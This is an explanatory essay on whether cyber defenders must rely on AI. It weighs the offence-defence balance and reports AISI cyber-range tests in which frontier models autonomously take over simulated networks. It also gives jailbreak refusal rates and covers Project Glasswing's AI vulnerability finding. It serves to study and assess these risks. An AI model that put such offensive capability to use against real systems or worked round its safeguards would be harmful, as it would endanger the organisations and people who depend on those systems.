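# Relying on AI to defend against AI in cybersecurity, monitoring and the military

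## What defensive reliance on AI means

Defensive reliance on AI means that a defence would fail if its AI systems were switched off. The issue arises mainly in computer security, but also when companies use AI to supervise other AI and when armed forces shoot down missiles and drones. Automatic defences are decades old, but AI systems that can investigate an incident, choose a response and carry it out are recent, and attackers have many of the same tools. *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) describes many security teams as still working out how far to let AI respond without a person approving each step.

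Suppose a hospital clerk's account logs in from an unfamiliar address at three in the morning and starts searching the server that holds patient records. The hospital's AI system can isolate the server, block the address or install a software fix within seconds, or it can wake the on-call analyst and wait. RCR Wireless' *The age of AI warfare* lists these kinds of automatic response. Security companies call the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to another "breakout time". CrowdStrike, one of the largest of these companies, reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. (Both figures come from CrowdStrike's own product data, and flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* criticizes them for selection bias.) An analyst can look at the evidence in 29 minutes but not in 27 seconds. But the clerk may just be working from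 a hotel, in which case isolating the server would needlessly cut the wards off from their records.

The hospital's system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. With a human in the loop, the analyst must approve each action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval and the analyst can stop it, though in a 27-second attack this mostly means undoing the agent's actions afterwards.

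### The four-step argument

People who want the hospital to let the agent act usually give one or two steps of a longer argument. Laid out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks that use AI outrun people.
2. Only AI of comparable capability can answer them.
3. That AI needs wide access to the systems it defends, and authority to act in them.
4. Conclusion: the power of AI systems and of their operators grows.

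The premises are common in the trade press. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* calls for "equally agentic defenses" and adds that such agents need deep knowledge of a company's software. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants AI "off the leash" so that it can find and remove threats at machine speed. These are industry opinion pieces, so they show that people make the argument but offer little evidence of whether it is sound. A more cautious source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), contains a version of the conclusion. It uses the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions.

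Evidence that people can keep up would refute premise 1. It could show that AI-assisted intrusions leave hours at the points where a defender has to decide, or that attackers gain no speed from AI. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) argues something close to this. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, holds that most criminals have not taken up generative AI and that it is one of the slowest forms of automation. But the essay also describes the SQL Slammer worm, which in 2003 doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. The White House's cybersecurity strategy of that year, as Lawfare recalls, already described attacks so fast that many victims "never have a chance to hear the alarms". Attacks were therefore too fast for people long before attackers used language models. This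 leaves premise 1 standing but weakens the step from it to premise 2, because speed alone has never been a reason to need AI.

Premise 2 is false if a defence with no AI, or with much weaker AI, can stop a highly capable AI attacker. flyingpenguin lists three candidates that need no AI model: dividing a network into compartments, changing credentials regularly and quarantining suspect machines automatically. Automatic quarantine follows a fixed rule and acts without waiting for a person, so it could give the hospital its 27-second response without AI. The best reply on behalf of premise 2 is that a worm repeats one method, whereas an AI attacker can try another when the first fails. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that probe large systems, test rare cases and change tactics quickly. Experiments are needed to find out whether fixed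 defences can stop such an attacker.

Premise 3 is false if capable AI can defend well with limited access and authority. An agent might read a copy of the source code and propose a repair to an engineer, or it might have permission only to isolate a machine for ten minutes. Defenders also have reasons to withhold authority from AI even when it would be useful. The National Academies warn that attackers may manipulate automated decisions, and *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, starts from the observation that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can.

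Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on whether "power" means the combined authority of all AI systems or a few companies' control over them, because the two can grow at different rates.

### Helping, needing and matching

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims. One is that AI helps defenders, which hardly anybody denies. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC list hardening systems and improving threat detection among its uses. People disagree about whether AI helps attackers more. Bengio and colleagues leave this open, as does Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term, because AI can let them do reconnaissance and search for flaws in very little time, while defenders still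 have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change working systems without breaking them. The Academies think defenders may gain later.

A stronger claim is that defenders need AI and will fail without it. In *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"*, Palmer (2026) attributes this view to Joe Slowick of Dataminr, who still wants people involved. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports the NCSC's public position that success depends on defenders embracing AI at least as quickly as their adversaries.

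*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system's flaws as a queue in which new flaws arrive, attackers exploit some and defenders remove others. When AI quadruples the arrival of flaws and the rate of attack while the defence stays the same, the expected number of exposed flaws grows substantially. AI enters the equations only as a multiplier on rates, so any other way of making the defence four times faster would work as well. The model therefore supports the claim that defenders must get faster, but the claim that only AI can make them faster needs separate evidence.

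Needing AI is also different from relying on it. A company that buys an AI product and then dismisses its analysts relies on that product, whether or not the company needed it. A small firm with old software may need AI but not rely on it, because it
 doesn't have any.

The strongest claim is that defenders need AI as powerful as the attacker's. This claim matters most politically because, if it is true, whoever controls the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) also decides who can defend themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* applies this to whole countries, which may lose access to equivalent capability because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. Open-weight models would lessen this problem because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and modify the models and nobody can recall them, but attackers can use them too.

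*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the related argument that defenders should build agents with attackers' skills, in order to predict which flaws attackers will actually use. However, it also notes that an AI agent need not be an expert hacker to do damage, because attempts cost so little that an attacker can fail many times and still profit. If attackers win by volume, a defender gains less from matching the intelligence of their best model than the slogan suggests. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a precedent from the 2000s, when hacking tools such as Metasploit became standard for both attackers and serious defenders, but human skill still mattered.

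### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. The idea comes from military studies, where scholars wanted to know when conquest is easy and whether easy conquest makes war more likely. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis described two aspects of the balance, which were how much each side can achieve with its spending and how much a state gains by striking first. Later writers mostly focused on spending. In Sean Lynn-Jones's standard illustration from 1995, an attacker who must invest $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million faces a balance of 3:1.

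Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who thought nobody could measure it. Stephen Van Evera proposed measuring it instead by the probability that a determined aggressor conquers a state with comparable resources.

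Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the 3:1 example assumes the ratio stays the same whatever the size of the war, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million just offsets $2 million. Often it does not. If a country builds a wall along half its border, the wall is nearly useless because the attacker can walk round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. Doubling both sides' budgets can therefore turn a hopeless defence into a good one, even though the ratio between the budgets is unchanged. When spending is low, extra money on both sides gives the attacker more gaps to exploit, until the defender can spend enough to fill them all and the advantage shifts back to the defender.

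They apply this to software, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not allow. A patch removes a vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and attacker and defender each find any given one with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attacker finds 100 × *p* of them, and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves the attacker with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable vulnerabilities. The middle column below shows this number. The last column changes one assumption, discussed later.

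| Chance *p* that each side finds a flaw | Attacker keeps, if the defender fixes all it finds | Attacker keeps, if the defender fixes half of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until *p* reaches 0.5, and help the defender after that. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated flaw-finding might favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

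The example is also relevant to the claim that defenders must match the attacker. At *p* = 0.5 the two sides are equal, and the attacker does better than at either end of the table. If the attacker finds 50 flaws, the defender would have to find 82 to leave the attacker with only nine usable ones. Even nine could be too many, because one flaw may be enough to break in. When each side finds 99 flaws in 100, the attacker still has about a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one that the defender missed.

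The result depends on Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifying assumptions that nobody adds new flaws during the period, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Relaxing the last assumption helps the defender, because if both sides ran the same tool and found the same flaws, the attacker would be left with none. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that real software keeps changing, that repairs can introduce new flaws, and that some attacks need several flaws at once.

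The most important assumption is that the defender fixes every flaw on every machine as soon as it finds it. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker keeps 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2) flaws, and the last column of the table rises throughout. That column eventually falls only if the defender fixes more than half. Murphy and Stone think many ordinary firms, which invest little in security and are slow to install patches, can't reach the part of the curve where the attacker's count falls.

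*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the number of attackers targeting a flaw as growing for as long as the flaw stays open. The expected total of successful exploits then stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. A defender who uses AI only to speed up repair can still lose, because attackers' activity may still grow faster than discovery.

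Outside software, growth on both sides may never come to favour the defender, even in principle. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of a hit, ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let through twenty. The defender cannot make up for this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drones, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

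## AI attackers on the UK AI Security Institute's test networks

The best measurements of whether AI attacks outpace people come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attackers or defenders. A tester places an AI agent on one machine, gives it a goal deep inside the network and leaves it alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agent solves the range only if it reaches the final goal. If the tester knows the route in advance, they can also count the completed steps to distinguish a model that nearly reached the goal from one that hardly started.

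AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Before it built test networks, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeds on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of those before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains together dozens of steps across many machines. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot retry would complete 32 steps in a row only about one time in five.

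### The Last Ones

The institute's first such range, The Last Ones, is a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned wiki page summarizing the institute's results from March 2026, gives about 14 hours, so any comparison with human speed on this range is rough.

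According to the wiki, the leading model of eighteen months earlier completed fewer than two of the steps. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, averaged 9.8 steps, or 15.6 with extended time, and completed 22 in its best run. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version finished in six of ten attempts and was the first model to clear both of the ranges AISI then had. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in that range's ordinary IT sections.

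These scores depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit. A failed run might therefore have succeeded with more tokens.

The Last Ones was also an easy target. Nobody was defending it, it lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown. AISI advised companies to install updates, restrict access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. None of that requires AI, so in April the results gave little support to premise 2, that only comparable AI can defend against an AI attacker.

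### Zero Energy

The institute then set out to build a network, Zero Energy, that followed this kind of advice. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The institute's earlier ranges always contained a weak path. Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in by itself when nobody has planted one, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

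The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. It was told to gain administrative control of the research part and was given no hints.

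AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in twelve runs are still a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

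GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also shows that the range was not simply easy. OpenAI's models went from never solving it to solving it every time, with no partial success in between. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin adds that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

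According to the technical report, which Zorz quotes, besides running known tools the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The case for premise 2 depends on AI attackers being able to adapt in this way.

The speed of the runs is less alarming than the headlines suggest. A company with analysts on shift can do a good deal in fifteen hours, or even in five, though not in a 27-second breakout. These times fit Hutchins's remark that generative AI is one of the slowest forms of automation. But the total doesn't show how the time was spread, and an attacker could study a network quietly for ten hours and then need only minutes for the last stretch. The cost is more worrying. If AI attackers outrun defenders on this evidence, it is mainly because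 they are cheap and numerous. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about sixty runs, which can all go on at once, while sixty simultaneous intrusions by people would take sixty skilled people.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests. Its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get past the safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten times and each attempt were independent, at least one request would get past Astra's safeguards 59 per cent of the time. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a whole intrusion needs the model to cooperate for hours,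 not just answer one request.

Probably the biggest omission is that nobody was monitoring the network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team and no incident response, whether by people or by AI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, suggests how much this could matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent. It hardly improved at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent against the older model's 51. A security team that noticed the intruder in the third hour of a fifteen-hour attack could have removed it, but the Zero Energy test cannot show whether the team would have needed AI to notice.

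Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the model succeeded in all eleven attempts on a network that AISI calls hardened. The two evaluators must mean different things by "hardened". Their tests clearly differ in difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on Irregular's simulated attacks and nothing on Zero Energy.

The models also started with more access than the designers intended. Zorz explains that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over any of the outward-facing machines. Because the runs skipped that stage, they are evidence about intruders who already have some kind of foothold inside the network. This makes the result narrower, but it still has some value because real intruders often do have a foothold, for instance through a stolen password.

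The tests also differed from real attacks in smaller ways. AISI turned off some Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, including one that guards login secrets. The machines had only the patches available before September 2026, so a company that installs updates promptly would have been somewhat better protected. The models only had to obtain one administrator's secret, not steal a database or shut down a factory.

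Zero Energy also doesn't look much like a real company. It is small and runs entirely on its own machines, while most organizations now depend on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It has no staff and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in real networks. It is hard to know whether these differences make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a real company, because cloud providers add defences, while careless staff and old equipment give attackers openings. Some omissions clearly make the models look weaker than they might be. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

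The NCSC took the results seriously despite these limits. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The lag of open-weight models

Users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, including its training to refuse requests, and its developer can't watch how they use it or close their accounts, as OpenAI can with its customers. AISI therefore tracks how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a separate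 index from the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the latest frontier models. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

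Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two, on a test network called Doing Life, which has baseline controls such as real-time antivirus. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, but they are enough to put the models in the same class. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 and that it refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't have to trick or modify it.

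From June to November is five months, which is within the July estimate, and AISI says the gap has "broadly held". AISI describes the gap as advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. When a closed model first solves a range, one company still controls who can use the model. Once an open-weight model catches up, no company can restrict access to those abilities again. Defenders have the months in between to fix their systems against attackers who can't access the closed model.

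GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, then between about March and June 2027 somebody will publish an open-weight model that can solve the Zero Energy range. That is not long for a firm that is slow to install patches, let alone one that has to replace old equipment. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that when the lag shrank in 2026, AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare. The estimate for Zero Energy could easily be wrong, since it extends a short trend and the range may be harder to catch up on than earlier tests. Some attackers won't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they have stolen a closed one, found a way round a closed model's safeguards or, in the case of some governments, built their own.

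### AI agents attacking and defending the same system

All these ranges measure attack without a capable defender. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measured both attacking and defending. In each of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking exercises, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full administrative access to its team's machine, and the attacking agent started with only the address of the other team's machine.

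With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Who came out ahead depended on what counted as a successful defence:

| What counts as success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gets into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defence: repairs at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defence: repairs a flaw and keeps the machine's services running throughout | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
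| Defence: does both, and nobody gets in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, the defenders had a much higher success rate than the attackers, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. By the stricter standards, the attackers had the higher success rate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. More than half of the defenders that repaired a flaw failed to keep every service running. In the introduction's hospital example, those agents would have repaired the flaw but also cut off the wards, at least for a while.

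Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but it is fairly weak evidence. With 46 teams, finding no significant difference does not show that the sides are equal. The attackers were also poor by 2026 standards. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. The strictest standard also credits a defender whose opponent never found a way in, whatever the reason. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. The finding more likely to hold up is that an AI defender can do well when judged on repairs but be mediocre when it also has to keep the system working.

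### Whom AI favours

In a broader 2025 review, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Yujin Potter and colleagues judged that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. The US National Academies agree. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Tipping the Scales*, also from 2025, that emerging AI capabilities could shift the balance towards offence.

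The measurements support part of this. Attackers' tools improved very fast during 2026, from completing half of The Last Ones in February to all of Zero Energy in November. But AISI's ranges contain only attackers, so they can't show whether attackers gained more than defenders. The contest that included both sides used a model that is now old, and it had no clear winner under realistic scoring. The case for a near-term attacker advantage therefore still rests mostly on the argument that defenders need longer than attackers to put a new model to use. The lag of open-weight models makes that argument more concrete, because it gives slow defenders a deadline in months. Neither the ranges nor the contest offers evidence for the National Academies' hope that defenders will eventually gain more.

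By September 2026, observers had seen no rise in real attacks to match the rise in test scores, although AI companies had caught people using their models for intrusions. This is evidence against the view that AI attackers had already overwhelmed defenders by then, but it is a poor guide to what comes next. One reason is that victims seldom know whether an intruder used AI. The main reason is that, until about November, most attackers who wanted a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the first to finish The Last Ones, had to get past the controls of the company that ran it. Mythos Preview dates from April, and with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equal was due between August and November. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only in November.

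## Project Glasswing: using AI to find software flaws first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to about fifty organizations that build or maintain widely used software, rather than releasing it to the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws in their code before attackers had a model that could find the same ones. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

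The strategy works only if defenders fix enough flaws before their head start ends. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in November, so defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

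DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws without help. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and each team's system had to find and patch them. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost of a task at about $152.

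These systems combined 2025 language models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until one makes it crash. The models were much weaker than Mythos Preview, so the result counts against the strict form of premise 2, in which defenders need AI as capable as the attacker's. But the organizers chose which kinds of flaw to plant, and they could check patches automatically. The patches also didn't need approval from a project's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source software, or installation by companies.

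### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

For open-source software, a flaw that Anthropic's models find goes through six steps:

1. The model scans the source code and lists candidate flaws. AI does nearly all of this work.
2. Someone confirms the flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce candidates and judge how serious they are.
3. The firm or Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without the outside check, often because a project has asked for them, and the maintainers then have to do the confirming.
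4. Somebody writes a patch. AI can draft it, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but a maintainer has to accept it.
5. The maintainers release a new version. By convention, they have 90 days before the finder publishes the details.
6. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

After the first step, the pace depends on how fast people can work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a backlog of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

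The programme gives little support to premise 3, that defensive AI needs wide access and authority. To find flaws, a model has to read the code and run a copy of the program, but it doesn't need control over live systems. Companies can keep that limit even when AI also writes the repair. Anthropic promises customers of *Claude Security*, a product that scans a company's code and drafts patches, that "nothing ships without your approval". But the backlog creates pressure to drop human checks. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic counted by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

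### Results from May to November

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks, mostly in their own software. Outsiders can't check that number, but they can follow the open-source part on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures for reported and patched flaws to a security mailing list.

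| Open-source flaws, all severities unless noted | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people checked | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Share of those confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The confirmed share is impressive, but it is based on only about a sixth of the candidates. These are not a random sample, because the firms check the most serious ones first. Anthropic also counts a flaw as confirmed if someone else had already reported it or if the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The model tends to overrate severity. Of the 1,752 candidates it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62 per cent.

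Maintainers' experience can be much worse than the confirmed share suggests. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and the other nine of the 34 still awaited a verdict. Years of close scrutiny have probably left curl with fewer serious flaws than most projects, so the same model would raise more false alarms there, but someone at curl still had to read them.

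*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, is the harshest reading of these numbers. It counts 217 fixes, not 629, and only 15 new ones since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two counts and finds that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, which is a different failing and a burden on any maintainer who received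 the same flaw twice.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme had got flaws repaired before attackers noticed them.

Repair went much faster when the same organization found and fixed the flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them.

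Many flaws could be found without a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code. Mythos Preview did find far more in the same kind of software. Mozilla found 271 flaws with it, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But while maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, a stronger model mostly adds to their backlog.

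### The 100-flaw example when repair is slow

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a program with 100 flaws, in which each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, can show how much the queue of unfixed flaws helps an attacker. If the defender fixes only a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the attacker still has, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*) flaws to exploit.

If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.06, roughly the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched by May, the attacker is left with about 85 flaws. If *r* is 0.12, the share patched by November, the attacker still has about 80. If the defender fixes every reported flaw, the attacker has 9.

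During a head start, the defender's *p* is high and the attacker's is low. If the attacker's *p* is 0.1, it finds only 10 flaws. It keeps between nine and ten of them when *r* is 0.06, but that is a small number, so slow repair does little harm at first. Once the attacker gets a model as good as the defender's, its *p* rises to 0.9 and it keeps 85 flaws, unless the defender has used the time to raise *r*.

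The 6 per cent in May understates the share that maintainers will eventually patch. Anthropic had sent most of the reports only recently, and the 90-day period was still running. A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to design repairs. Anthropic may also miss some patches because projects do not always announce them.

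The November figures give a rough upper limit on the improvement. If all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months. The true share is probably lower because some of the patches must belong to later reports, though counting unannounced patches and excluding the duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its totals would raise it. If *r* were 0.39, the attacker would keep about 58 flaws.

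However, 12 per cent may overstate *r*, because it leaves out every real flaw still waiting for a person to check it. The example defines *r* as a share of the flaws the defender has found, and Anthropic has not yet reported most of its candidates to anyone. Patches amount to 1.7 per cent of the November candidates, but that figure is too pessimistic because many of the candidates may be false alarms or duplicates.

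### Two flaws in PHP

PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, went through the whole pipeline in public. An outside audit in 2024 found one of two serious flaws, but PHP's developers did not fix it. Greig (2026) explains why in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Some possible fixes would have broken existing websites, while others would have made sites easier to knock offline or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other work. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has one full-time staff member.

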